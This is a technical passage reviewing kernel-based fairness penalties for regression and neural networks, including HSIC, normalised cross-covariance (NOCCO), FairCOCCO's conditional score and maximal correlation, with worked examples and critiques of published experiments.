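
The values at S = −1 and S = 1 now have a correlation of 2/3. The variance of their difference has fallen from 2 to 0.4, while the variance of their sum is still 2. The change to the prior therefore shrinks only the trend in S.

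Suppose the outcomes are 0, 1 and 2, and λ = 1. Under the original prior, the predictions are 0, 0.5 and 1. Under the modified prior, they are 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67, so the gap between the lowest and highest predictions shrinks from 1 to 1/3. The closed-form ridge solution with η = 6 gives the same predictions.

To predict for new people, the covariance has to extend beyond the training points. The modified kernel is

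$$k_\delta(x,x') = k(x,x') - k(x)^\top HLH\left(K\,HLH + \delta^{-1} I\right)^{-1} k(x'),$$

which needs neither the inverse of K nor the new person's S, unless S is one of the inputs. It does need the inputs and attributes of everyone in the training sample. This is unusual for a prior, since recruiting a different sample changes what the model assumes about the same person. It is nevertheless a valid Gaussian process, because it uses no outcomes.

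A few months earlier, *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models* (Tan, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2019) had constructed a fair Gaussian-process prior by restricting the function space to a subspace in which every function satisfies the chosen fairness criterion. Li and colleagues' prior keeps every function but makes the unfair ones less likely, so a user can move gradually from the ordinary model towards strict parity by raising η.

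### Error bars and hyperparameters

Making the prior more restrictive can only reduce the posterior variance, which narrows the error bars. In the three-person example, the variance of the prediction at S = 1 falls from 1/2 to 1/3 with the same data, because the new prior treats large differences along S as less likely. If people's outcomes really do differ with S, the intervals can be too narrow and in the wrong place. They describe uncertainty about the function under the fairness assumption, so they are not a reliable guide to how far off a forecast may be.

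They are better used to measure uncertainty about fairness itself. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) derives a posterior distribution for a fairness measure from a Bayesian linear regression. We can do the same here by drawing many functions from the posterior and computing the dependence of each on S. In the example, the covariance between prediction and attribute has a posterior mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.19. Three people are too few to tell whether the function still rises with S, and the predictions alone would not show this uncertainty.

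The second benefit is a way to choose hyperparameters such as the kernel widths and the noise variance. The marginal likelihood is the probability density that the model assigns to the observed outcomes after averaging over all functions in the prior:

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\, y^\top (K_\delta+\lambda I)^{-1} y - \tfrac12 \log\det(K_\delta+\lambda I) - \tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

The first term measures how well the outcomes fit the prior, and the second counts against priors that spread over too many possible outcomes. Gradient ascent on the sum sets all the hyperparameters together, without a separate validation sample. Ridge regression usually uses cross-validation, which tests settings on held-out data. Kanagawa and colleagues point out that cross-validation normally considers only prediction error, while the likelihood also takes the predicted variances into account.

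Li and colleagues also want to study which inputs matter under a fairness constraint. One way is to give each input its own kernel width and fit all the widths by marginal likelihood. An input with a very large width hardly affects the predictions, so comparing the widths at η = 0 and at a high η shows which inputs the ordinary model used for information about S.

People should decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness, so the fairness weight should not be one of the hyperparameters set by maximising the marginal likelihood. In the three-person example, the likelihood is highest with no penalty when the outcomes are 0, 1 and 2, but with an infinitely strong penalty when they are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The weight that maximises it depends on how the recorded outcomes vary with S, and if those outcomes are biased, the likelihood will favour keeping the bias.

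### How the kernel width distorts HSIC

The width of the kernel on S is also a hyperparameter, and here HSIC has a flaw that is easy to see in Kanagawa and colleagues' description of it. They describe HSIC as the squared covariance between the two variables after each is transformed by its own random function from a Gaussian process, averaged over all draws of the functions. With a linear kernel on the predictions, HSIC is the average squared covariance between f(X) and a random function of S.

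If the kernel on S is very wide, these random functions are nearly flat over the range of the data, so their covariance with the predictions is close to zero, however strongly the predictions depend on S. For example, suppose the prediction equals S, which is the most extreme dependence, and S is normal with variance 1. HSIC is 0.19 with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and 0.0097 with one of width 10, so widening the kernel reduces the penalty twentyfold without changing any prediction.

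For large widths σ, the penalty is approximately Cov(Ŷ, S)²/σ², so it penalises only linear trends and falls by a factor of four each time the width doubles. For very small widths, if everyone has a different value of S, the kernel similarity between any two people approaches zero and the penalty approaches the variance of all the predictions divided by n. It then pulls every prediction towards the average, whether or not the differences between predictions are related to S.

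An automatic hyperparameter search can improve the objective while making the predictions less fair. Widening the kernel on S weakens the penalty and lets the model fit biased outcomes more closely. Pérez-Suay and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the width that gave the highest dependence, but that adds a separate step.

In practice, the effect may be modest if the width is set sensibly in advance. *FairSplit* (2026) tests an HSIC penalty for classifying celebrity photographs, with Gaussian widths from 2 to 10. At every width, the penalty reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 53% to 65% relative to ordinary training. With a Laplacian kernel and the same fairness weight, the reduction was only 33%, so a weight that suits one kernel can be too weak for another.

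### From covariance to correlation

Ordinary covariance has a similar defect, since it changes when someone records incomes in cents instead of euros. Correlation removes the defect by dividing by the standard deviations. Fukumizu, Gretton and colleagues, in *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence*, use the same idea for the cross-covariance operator Σ. Let Σ_ŶŶ be the operator that holds the covariances among functions of the prediction, and Σ_SS the one for functions of the attribute. The normalised cross-covariance operator, or NOCCO, is the operator V that satisfies

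$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\hat Y\hat Y}^{1/2}\; V\; \Sigma_{SS}^{1/2}.$$

The operator norm of V is at most 1, just as a correlation cannot exceed 1. The dependence measure is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of V, which for suitable kernels equals a chi-squared divergence that does not depend on the kernels.

To estimate it, let R be the matrix

$$R = HLH\,(HLH + n\varepsilon I)^{-1},$$

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the inverse stable, and let R_Ŷ be the corresponding matrix for the predictions, with M in place of L. The estimate is Tr(R_Ŷ R).

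Fukumizu and colleagues tested how well such measures detect weak dependence. They drew 100 samples of 200 points from two independent variables and rotated each sample by a small angle, which makes the variables dependent but leaves them uncorrelated. At 4.5 degrees, a test based on HSIC missed the dependence in 92 samples when the kernel width was the median distance between points, and in 44 when they chose the width by a more careful method. The normalised measure missed it in 20 and 11 samples respectively, so it was more sensitive with both widths and less affected by a poor choice of width.

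However, the choice of kernels stops mattering only with unlimited data. *Cross-Domain Object Matching with Model Selection* (2010) notes that with a finite sample the estimate depends on the kernels and on ε, which the user has to tune by hand.

### Normalising only the attribute

As a fairness penalty, NOCCO has another drawback. With a linear kernel on the predictions, the estimate becomes

$$\mathrm{Tr}(R_{\hat Y} R) = \frac{f^\top R f}{f^\top H f + n\varepsilon}.$$

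The predictions now also appear in the denominator, so the objective is no longer quadratic in f. Setting its derivative to zero therefore does not give a system of linear equations, and both the closed-form solution and the Gaussian-process interpretation are lost.

Li and colleagues therefore normalise only the part that belongs to S. They use the operator ΣΣ_SS^(−1/2), which removes the influence of the kernel on the attribute and leaves the predictions on their original scale. With a linear kernel on the predictions, its estimated squared norm is

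$$\frac1n\, f^\top R f.$$

This is the HSIC penalty with HLH/n replaced by R, so everything derived for HSIC carries over. The ridge weights are

$$\alpha = (K + \lambda I + \eta R K)^{-1}y,$$

and the covariance of the modified prior is (K⁻¹ + (η/λ)R)⁻¹.

The new penalty measures how much of the variance of f(X) can be explained by S. The vector Rf contains the fitted values from a kernel ridge regression that predicts f(X) from S, and the penalty equals the variance of f(X) minus the minimum of that regression's objective. With a characteristic kernel, plenty of data and a small ε, the penalty approaches Var(E[f(X) | S]), the variance of the average prediction across values of S. This is zero exactly when parity in expectation holds. The fully normalised version divides by the total variance, so it measures the share that S explains.

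Moving every prediction halfway towards the overall average divides the amount by four but leaves the share almost unchanged. The partially normalised penalty can therefore fall just because the predictions vary less. The loss term limits this, because such predictions are usually less accurate, but the spread of the predictions is still worth checking alongside the penalty.

The normalisation makes the penalty less sensitive to the kernel width. Each eigenvector of HLH is a pattern that predictions could follow across values of S. HSIC weights each pattern in proportion to its eigenvalue μ, which can vary by orders of magnitude with the width. The new penalty uses weights proportional to μ/(μ + nε), which is close to 1 whenever μ is much larger than nε. In the example where the prediction equals S, with ε = 0.001, increasing the width from 1 to 10 lowers the new penalty from 0.98 to 0.91,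 whereas HSIC fell twentyfold.

The normalisation also makes the penalty treat slow and fast patterns more equally. In the earlier age example, HSIC was about 80 times smaller for the faster wave than for the slower one. With the normalised penalty, that factor falls to about 1.3 for ages spread evenly over 60 years and ε = 0.001.

Choosing ε is now the hard part. If it is too large, the penalty behaves like HSIC again. If it is too small and everyone has a different age, the ridge regression can reproduce each person's prediction from their exact age, and the penalty becomes the variance of all the predictions. Kamishima and colleagues' mutual information penalty failed in the same way. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that the full measure converges if ε shrinks to zero slowly enough for ε³n to keep growing, but this does not tell us which value to use for a particular sample. Since the penalty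 is based on a regression, a natural way to choose ε and the kernel width is to check how well that regression predicts f(X) from S on held-out people.

Petrulionyte and colleagues use this same variance as their penalty. They estimate it with a second neural network that predicts the model's output from S, and update the two networks alternately. They note that a 2018 method by Komiyama and colleagues had already limited the share of variance that the attribute explains, but its algorithms were for linear and kernel models.

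One of their tests used artificial data with a known right answer. The average of one input followed a wave in the sensitive attribute S, designed to have no linear correlation with S. A second input had a constant average but a changing spread. One of the two new methods stayed close to the best possible trade-off over almost the whole range, reducing the use of the first input and retaining the second. An HSIC penalty with linear kernels did not detect the wave. The comparison did not include a Gaussian kernel on S with partial normalisation, which is meant for this situation.

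### Accuracy when the labels are biased

Li and colleagues tested the approach on artificial data and on predicting incomes and crime, and report that it could make decisions fairer. They assume the labels are biased, so a model's accuracy measured against those labels can fall even as its predictions get closer to the truth.

For example, suppose the true quantity U and the attribute S are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and bias makes the recorded labels U + S instead of U. The inputs are S and W = U + S. An ordinary model reproduces the labels exactly by predicting W, which has a correlation of 0.71 with S. Leaving S out of the inputs doesn't change the predictions, because W is still an input.

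When the inputs include S, the kernel on S is linear and the ridge weight is negligible, the HSIC penalty changes the prediction to U + S/(1 + η). At η = 4, the correlation with S is 0.20, and the mean squared distance from the truth falls from 1 to 0.04. The mean squared distance from the labels rises from 0 to 0.64, so a developer who has only the labels would see the model become less accurate.

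The best fairness weight depends on how much of the pattern in S is bias. If the truth were U + 0.2S, the predictions would match it exactly at η = 4, and any higher weight would also remove part of the truth. The labels are the same in both cases, so the developer cannot use them to choose the weight.

Another common approach is to decorrelate the inputs from S before training by subtracting from each input the part that S predicts. This can destroy the signal even when the true function is fair. Suppose one group has an input X of 0 or 1, the other has 2 or 3, and all four values are equally common. The true function is 1 when X is 1 or 2, and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 for half of each group, so it is independent of group.

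The group averages of X are 0.5 and 2.5. Subtracting them leaves −0.5 for people who had 0 or 2, and +0.5 for people who had 1 or 3. Each remainder combines one value where the true function is 0 with one where it is 1, so the adjusted X no longer helps predict the function. Decorrelation removes information from the inputs before we know which function of them is needed. A dependence penalty acts on the final prediction, and it is zero for the true function in this example.

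### Predicting crime rates

Crime prediction raises the same problem, because reported crime depends on where people call the police and where officers patrol, as well as where crimes take place. Some of the accuracy lost by adding a penalty may be accuracy at predicting calls and patrols rather than crime, and there is no true function to check against.

Petrulionyte and colleagues compared penalties on the Communities and Crime data, which cover 1,994 US communities. The sensitive attribute had ten numbers per community: four racial or ethnic shares, four age shares, the share born abroad and the share with limited English. Over most of the range, the HSIC penalty with linear kernels achieved about as low an error for a given level of unfairness as their two neural methods. A penalty on the share of variance that the attribute linearly explains, which resembles full normalisation, reached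 the lowest unfairness but lost much more accuracy. Because one of these two penalties was used with a linear model and the other with a neural one, the comparison cannot show which form of normalisation is better. The results do suggest that the average prediction in these data varies mostly linearly with the attribute and, if so, a carefully chosen kernel on S would improve little on a linear one.

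## A normalised conditional penalty for neural networks

Li and colleagues normalised only the attribute's side of their penalty, because normalising both sides would have ruled out a closed-form solution. Neural networks have no closed-form solution anyway. They learn by gradient descent, which changes the network's weights in many small steps and works with any differentiable penalty. Liu, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) therefore use the fully normalised operator, NOCCO, in a method called FairCOCCO, described in *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes*. FairCOCCO uses Gaussian kernels on both the predictions and the attribute, so it responds to differences in spread as well as in averages. It also covers equalised odds, which plain HSIC does not.

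### The case for conditioning on the outcome

Demographic parity removes every difference in predictions between groups, including differences that have a legitimate reason. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, illustrate this with cannabis charges in Washington State. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, an African American adult there was 2.8 times as likely to face a misdemeanour charge as an Anglo American adult. Ritov and colleagues argue that this figure alone does not show that the police targeted African Americans, since rates of cannabis use may have differed. If those rates did differ, police who charged every user and nobody else would still violate demographic parity.

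The remedy is to compare only people who share some relevant characteristic. If that characteristic is the true outcome, the requirement is equalised odds, and police who charged every user and nobody else would satisfy it. Sometimes another characteristic is more suitable, such as the department to which a student applies. In 1973 the graduate division at Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but comparing applicants within departments revealed a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. Equal overall rates can also hide unequal treatment within departments if the disparities cancel out.

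Conditioning on a characteristic permits any disparity that the characteristic accounts for. For example, if an insurer may set premiums by postcode in a segregated city, requiring parity among drivers with the same postcode rules out very little. Equalised odds conditions on the recorded outcome, so it has the same weakness when those outcomes are biased.

### The conditional operator

Write V with two subscripts for the NOCCO between two variables. Liu and colleagues define the conditional operator as

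$$V_{\hat Y S\mid Y} = V_{\hat Y S} - V_{\hat Y Y}\,V_{YS}.$$

The second term is the dependence between prediction and attribute expected from their separate links to the outcome. With linear kernels and scalar variables, each V is a correlation. If the correlation is 0.8 between Ŷ and Y and 0.5 between Y and S, then Y alone accounts for a correlation of 0.4 between Ŷ and S. If the actual correlation is 0.6, the remainder is 0.2. With Gaussian kernels, the operator performs this subtraction for a whole space of functions at once. Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, describe the unnormalised version as a partial covariance between functions of two variables, given functions of the third.

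A value of zero does not guarantee equalised odds, because the partial covariance of any pair of functions is an average of their covariances at each value of Y, and covariances of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose half of all loan applicants would repay, and older applicants (S = 1) and younger applicants (S = −1) are equally common among those who would repay and those who would not. A lender's model gives a score of S to everyone who would repay and −S to everyone else. Within each group, the score depends only on age. But the covariance between the score and S is 1 for those who would repay and −1 for the others, so the average is 0. Other functions of S also give an average of 0, because S has only two values.

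The solution is to replace S by the pair S̈ = (S, Y). A function of the pair can change sign with Y, for example by being S for people who would repay and −S for the rest, and its average covariance with the score is 1. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) gives the general version: if two variables are dependent given a third, some weighting by the third variable will reveal it. The operator that FairCOCCO needs is therefore

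$$V_{\hat Y\ddot S\mid Y} = V_{\hat Y\ddot S} - V_{\hat Y Y}\,V_{Y\ddot S}.$$

Liu and colleagues omit the dots from most of their formulas to simplify the notation, so anyone who implements the formulas as written will get the version in which unfair treatment can cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues give two conditions under which a value of zero means conditional independence. The product of the kernels on all three variables must be characteristic, and the kernel on Y must be rich enough to approximate any function of Y with finite variance. Gaussian kernels meet both conditions. A linear kernel on Y fails the second because it would remove only the linear part of what Y explains.

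### From the operator to a score

To estimate the penalty from data, let R_Ŷ, R_Y and R_S̈ be the regularised matrices from the previous section, computed from the predictions, the outcomes and the pairs. The squared norm of the operator is then

$$\hat D = \mathrm{Tr}\big[R_{\hat Y}\,(I-R_Y)\,R_{\ddot S}\,(I-R_Y)\big].$$

Multiplying by I − R_Y leaves the residuals of a kernel ridge regression on Y. The estimate measures how strongly the predictions depend on the part of the pair that Y does not explain. It does not require estimating conditional densities, which Sheng and Sriperumbudur (2019) point out is necessary for the corresponding distance-based measure in *On Distance and Kernel Measures of Conditional Independence*.

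The weak point is the regression on Y. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) identifies this kind of step, estimating averages given the conditioning variable, as the main challenge for kernel measures of conditional dependence. The pair S̈ contains Y, so any part of Y that the regression misses stays in the residuals. An accurate prediction also depends on that part, so the penalty treats accuracy as unfairness.

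The size of D̂ is hard to interpret, so Liu and colleagues divide it by the largest value that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\hat D}{\lVert R_{\hat Y}(I-R_Y)\rVert\;\lVert R_{\ddot S}(I-R_Y)\rVert},$$

where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. For demographic parity, the matrix R_Y disappears and R_S replaces R_S̈, which leaves Tr(R_Ŷ R_S) divided by the norms of R_Ŷ and R_S.

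Liu and colleagues describe a score of 1 as perfectly unfair, but a prediction can depend entirely on S and score far less. For example, if a lender approves everyone above a certain age and nobody else, and ages are normally distributed, the demographic parity score cannot exceed about 0.36 with Liu and colleagues' settings. This is because a yes/no decision can vary in only one way, while a Gaussian kernel on age distinguishes about eight patterns, all of which contribute to the norm of R_S.

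The conditional score has another problem when predictions are very good. A perfect prediction satisfies equalised odds, but it has no variation left once Y is known, so the numerator and denominator both approach zero as predictions approach perfection. In practice, the score is then a ratio of two small regression errors.

### Training with the penalty

Training minimises the network's average loss plus η times D̂, without the division that turns D̂ into a score. Liu and colleagues set the width of each Gaussian kernel to the median distance between data points and fix ε, which stabilises the inverses, at 0.0001. The median rule needs an exception for yes/no variables. Unless the two values are almost equally common, more than half of all pairs of people have the same value, so the median distance is zero.

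Like kernel ridge regression, computing the penalty takes on the order of n³ operations for a sample of n people, or about 27 trillion for 30,000 people. A low-rank Cholesky decomposition reduces this to about r²n by approximating each similarity matrix using r of its columns. With r = 100, that is about 300 million operations. The approximation works because the eigenvalues of a Gaussian similarity matrix usually fall quickly, so a few columns contain most of the information.

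The other remedy is to compute the penalty on mini-batches, the small random subsets on which neural networks normally train. A batch of 256 people takes about 17 million operations by the same count, and the 117 batches that cover 30,000 people take about 2 billion, less than a ten-thousandth of the full calculation.

However, small batches give poor estimates. Liu and colleagues found that the score stabilised only in batches larger than 256, yet they trained with batches of 64, 128 or 256. Like HSIC, the estimate is above zero even when the variables are independent. For two independent normal variables, the demographic parity score averages roughly 0.15 in batches of 64 and 0.04 in batches of 256. Random variation of a similar size adds noise to every training step, whereas a constant bias would not affect training.

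### Why separate penalties can miss combinations

Many laws protect several attributes at once, and adding a separate penalty for each can miss discrimination against combinations of them. Suppose a lender has four equally large groups of applicants and approves all Black men and all white women, but no Black women or white men. The approval rate is 50% for each sex and each race, so a penalty on sex and a penalty on race would both be zero. Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering in 2018.

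The same can happen with numeric attributes such as age and income, and FairCOCCO uses the remedy mentioned earlier, a single kernel on the whole vector of attributes. Independence from the vector implies independence from each attribute. A single penalty also needs only one fairness weight instead of one per attribute. With separate penalties, reducing dependence on one attribute can increase dependence on another.

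### Experiments with several attributes

Liu and colleagues tested this with small two-layer networks, aiming for equalised odds. They chose η from 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 by cross-validation and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared FairCOCCO with an ordinary network and with two other penalties on the same network. FACL penalises maximal correlation and handles one attribute at a time, so they gave it a separate term for each attribute. FARMI penalises mutual information and requires categories, so they also split each numeric attribute at its median during training, which discards most of its information. The joint score in the table is the conditional score for all the attributes together.

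| Data set and measure | Ordinary network | FACL | FARMI | FairCOCCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, squared error | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Communities and Crime, joint score | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| KDD-Census, accuracy | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| KDD-Census, joint score | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Credit Card, accuracy | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Credit Card, joint score | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

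On Communities and Crime, where the attributes are the ethnic shares of each community, FairCOCCO cut the joint score by more than half but almost tripled the error. The competing methods increased the error slightly more and reduced the score less. The loss of accuracy appears much smaller on KDD-Census, where the task is to predict high incomes and the attributes are sex, race and age. This is weak evidence that the network stayed useful, because about 94% of the people in those data have incomes below the threshold. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 94% accurate, and its predictions would not depend on any of the attributes.

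On a set of student records with age and sex as attributes, the penalty hardly worked. The joint score fell from 0.16 to 0.14, while the squared error rose from 0.25 to 0.29. The test set had only about 130 students, so the estimate's upward bias may account for much of the remaining 0.14.

The joint score also favours FairCOCCO, because FairCOCCO minimises a rescaled version of that score in training. As a separate check, Liu and colleagues split each attribute at its median and compared true positive rates above and below it. For the share of Black residents, the gap fell from 0.25 to 0.07 with FairCOCCO and to 0.10 with both rival methods. The standard deviations over the ten runs were between 0.05 and 0.08, so FairCOCCO's advantage is smaller than the variation between runs.

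They made the same comparison on four data sets with a yes/no attribute. On the Adult data, with sex as the attribute, FairCOCCO reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.19 to 0.04, and accuracy fell from 84% to 83%. A method from 2018 reached a gap of 0.01 with 81% accuracy, so their claim that FairCOCCO was the fairest on every data set but one is wrong. This gap covers only half of equalised odds, since it leaves out false positives.

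To show that the penalty works with other kinds of model and data, they fine-tuned an image network to recognise wavy hair in celebrity photographs. The gap between men and women fell from 0.18 to 0.02, and accuracy from 81% to 80%. They also trained a network to imitate doctors' decisions about treating sepsis in intensive care. For this network, the score for gender fell from 0.13 to 0.04, and accuracy from 82% to 81%.

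Liu and colleagues say that no existing method naturally protects several attributes of any type, but in their own overview they credit Fair Kernel Learning with doing so, and Pérez-Suay and colleagues protected gender and race together in 2017. The experiments omit the most informative comparison, with an HSIC penalty, so they cannot show how much of the benefit comes from normalising the operator and how much from using a joint kernel.

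Liu and colleagues also misread one of their statistical tests. With η = 2, a test of conditional independence gave a p-value of 0.90, and they conclude that the predictions are conditionally independent of the attribute with 90% probability. A p-value is the chance of seeing at least this much dependence if the variables were conditionally independent. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* also explains why such tests often miss real dependence. Accuracy in that experiment dropped from 78% to 61%.

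### When equalised odds is out of reach

On the crime data, the squared error was higher with the equalised odds penalty (0.63) than with the demographic parity penalty (0.49). One would expect equalised odds to reduce accuracy less, since a perfect prediction satisfies it. The two penalties may not have been equally strict. More fundamentally, imperfect predictions usually violate equalised odds, and sometimes no useful prediction can satisfy it.

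In the earlier model, Y = X + ε₁ and S = X + ε₂, with normal variables and variances of 1 for X, 1 for ε₁ and 1/4 for ε₂. The most accurate prediction is X, but among people with the same Y, those with a higher S tend to have a higher X. The prediction 1.5X − S satisfies equalised odds exactly, and its mean squared distance from X is 0.5. The best linear prediction under demographic parity is X − 0.8S, with a distance of 0.8, so equalised odds indeed reduces accuracy less in this model.

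This solution depends on the normal distribution. *Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) studies linear data in which the attribute S affects both the input X and the outcome Y. It proves that, under mild conditions, no linear prediction that uses X can satisfy equalised odds if the noise in X or the noise in Y is not normal. It also shows that a prediction function of any form has to match the distribution of the inputs so that, for each value of Y, its predictions have the same distribution at every value of S. Constant predictions always satisfy this. So does any function of X alone if X is independent of S given Y, but that is rarely true in practice.

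Randomness can help a lender satisfy equalised odds. Suppose that 80% of the people in group A who would repay a loan pass a credit check, and 30% of those who would default. In group B, the figures are 60% and 10%. Without randomness, the lender can satisfy equalised odds only by approving everybody or nobody. But it could approve a random five sixths of the people who pass in group A, and in group B everyone who passes plus a random sixth of those who fail. In both groups, two thirds of the people who would repay and a quarter of those who would default then get a loan.

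Tang and Zhang prove that randomised predictions can satisfy equalised odds in regression under mild conditions. The theorem guarantees that these predictions depend on the inputs, but not that they are accurate. They construct such predictions by giving a neural network random noise as an extra input and training it with a kernel penalty on conditional dependence, much like FairCOCCO's. On simulated data with non-normal noise, a statistical test rejected equalised odds almost every time for deterministic predictions and much less often for randomised ones. The difference was smaller on Communities and Crime. Adding noise to a linear model did not help there, because the noise only blurs a prediction that is already unfair.

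FairCOCCO's networks are deterministic, so in regression its penalty usually cannot reach zero while the predictions are still useful, and a very large η pushes the network towards predicting a constant. Random predictions avoid this, but two identical applicants can then receive different decisions by chance, which Tang and Zhang themselves consider a concern when the stakes are high.

### Penalising the embedding instead

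A network turns its inputs into an embedding, a list of numbers from which the final layer computes the prediction. *FairSplit* applies the penalty to this embedding. If the embedding is independent of the sensitive attribute, so is every prediction computed from it.

The method divides the dimensions of the embedding into a Fair Space, which the final layer uses, and a Sensitive Space, which it does not. Training lowers the dependence between the Fair Space and the sensitive attribute and raises it for the Sensitive Space, so that the network can encode sensitive information there. A dimension belongs to the Fair Space if it varies less among people with the same outcome than among people in the same sensitive group. The main text calls the penalty HSIC, but an appendix specifies NOCCO. NOCCO's normalisation may explain why the results changed so little across kernel widths in the test described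 earlier.

On celebrity photographs, a network with ordinary training predicted the label "attractive" at rates that differed by 52.8 percentage points between men and women. Li and colleagues' HSIC penalty on the predictions reduced this gap to 23.9 points, a penalty on the whole embedding reduced it to 26.6, and the full method reduced it to 18.3, all with similar predictive performance. Moving the penalty to the embedding therefore did not help by itself, and the improvement came from the division into two spaces. On the Adult data, the full method reduced the gap from 19.4 points to 1.0. But at the worst possible decision threshold the gap was still 19.8 points, compared with 11.2 for the HSIC penalty on predictions, so a user who moved the threshold could bring back much of the disparity.

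*FairSplit* also proves that, with a linear final layer, the gap between the groups' average outputs is at most a constant times the square root of a linear-kernel HSIC. On trained models, this bound was 2 to 14 times the actual gap. The Fair Space is not really independent of the attribute, since a nonlinear classifier could still recover the attribute from it. The experiments use only categorical attributes such as gender and race. The penalty would work with age as a number, but the rule that assigns dimensions to the two spaces requires groups.

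### Allowing some causal paths and not others

Equalised odds permits any difference that accompanies a difference in the outcome, however it arose. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, instead ask the user to draw a causal diagram and mark which paths are acceptable. In predicting reoffending, for example, age might affect the number of earlier offences, which a court may consider, but it should not affect the risk score directly.

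Earlier causal methods compare predictions at pairs of attribute values, which is impractical when the attribute has many values. Edström and colleagues use derivatives instead. Suppose the direct effect of S on the outcome is not allowed, but the effect of another input W is allowed. The derivative of the prediction with respect to S must then be zero, and its derivative with respect to W must equal that of the expected outcome. They prove that a prediction can meet both requirements only if the effect of W on the expected outcome is the same at every value of S. For instance, if the expected outcome is S × W, the effect of W is S, and a prediction that does not depend on S cannot reproduce it.

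Edström and colleagues simulated a case where both requirements are possible, with Y = −S + Z + W plus noise. W was S plus noise, and Z was correlated with S through a hidden common cause. The fair prediction is Z + W, but leaving S out makes the best linear prediction 0.8Z + 0.4W, because Z and W take over part of the effect of S. They therefore train an ordinary network first and then retrain it with penalties on the derivative for S and on any change in the derivatives for Z and W. Across 500 simulated data sets, stronger penalties brought the network closer to both requirements. When the outcome was S × Z × W plus noise, stronger penalties reduced the direct effect of S but did not bring the effects of Z and W closer to their true values.

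The fair prediction in the linear case, Z + W, has a correlation of 0.80 with S. It is highly unfair by the standard of demographic parity, and a demographic parity penalty would push the correlation towards zero. Whether the correlation is acceptable depends on the diagram, and in particular on whether S should be allowed to act through W.

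## Maximal correlation as a penalty

HSIC and NOCCO add up the dependence between many functions of the prediction and many functions of the attribute. In *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019) start from the single strongest association. Their measure, maximal correlation, became the main alternative to kernel measures for continuous attributes, and Liu and colleagues used it as a baseline called FACL. The penalty that Mary and colleagues minimise is also a sum, which makes the two approaches more similar than they first appear.

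### The strongest association and the rest

Maximal correlation, or HGR after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, is the largest Pearson correlation that any transformations of two variables can produce:

$$\mathrm{HGR}(\hat Y,S)=\sup_{g,h}\;\mathrm{Corr}\big(g(\hat Y),\,h(S)\big).$$

The functions g and h need only have finite, non-zero variance. HGR is 0 exactly when Ŷ and S are independent, and it is 1 if some function of the prediction always equals some function of the attribute. In the three-point example, where Ŷ = S², HGR is 1 even though the ordinary correlation is 0. HGR has no kernel width to choose, and it does not depend on the units of either variable.

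HGR is the first in a list of correlations σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, where each later one comes from the most correlated pair of functions that are uncorrelated with those in the earlier pairs. Suppose one lender approves everyone over 40 and nobody else, while another assigns each applicant one of ten interest rates according to age band. The interest rates reveal much more about age than the approval decisions do, but HGR is 1 in both cases. The sum of the squared correlations is 1 for the first lender and 9 for the second.

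HSIC is a sum of squared covariances, so it gives little weight to patterns that involve few people. If 1% of applicants are over 85, a lender gives all of them a score that nobody else receives, and scores are otherwise unrelated to age, then the maximal correlation (HGR) is 1, while HSIC with Gaussian kernels is below 0.0004. Maximal correlation is therefore better at detecting unequal treatment of a small minority, though a sample may contain too few people from that minority to estimate it well.

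### The link to the cross-covariance operator

Take all functions of Ŷ and all functions of S that have mean zero and finite variance, and use covariance as the inner product in each space. A function's length is then its standard deviation. Let V be the operator that satisfies

$$\langle g, Vh\rangle = \mathrm{Cov}\big(g(\hat Y),h(S)\big).$$

If g and h have length 1, the right-hand side is their correlation. Its largest possible value is the largest singular value of V, which is therefore the maximal correlation. V is the normalised operator behind NOCCO, but defined on all square-integrable functions instead of the function spaces of two kernels.

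The squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of V is the sum of all the squared singular values. To calculate it, write p(y, s) for the joint density and p(y) and p(s) for the individual ones. The covariance above is then

$$\iint g(y)\,h(s)\left[\frac{p(y,s)}{p(y)p(s)}-1\right]p(y)\,p(s)\,dy\,ds.$$

The expression in brackets plays the part of the entries of a matrix, and the squared norm is the average of its square:

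$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2=\iint\left[\frac{p(y,s)}{p(y)p(s)}-1\right]^2p(y)\,p(s)\,dy\,ds=\chi^2.$$

This is the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution and the distribution that Ŷ and S would have if they were independent. HGR² is one term of the sum, so Mary and colleagues penalise χ² as an upper bound on it. Fukumizu and colleagues showed in 2007 that NOCCO's squared norm equals the same divergence for suitable kernels, so with unlimited data the two penalties measure the same quantity.

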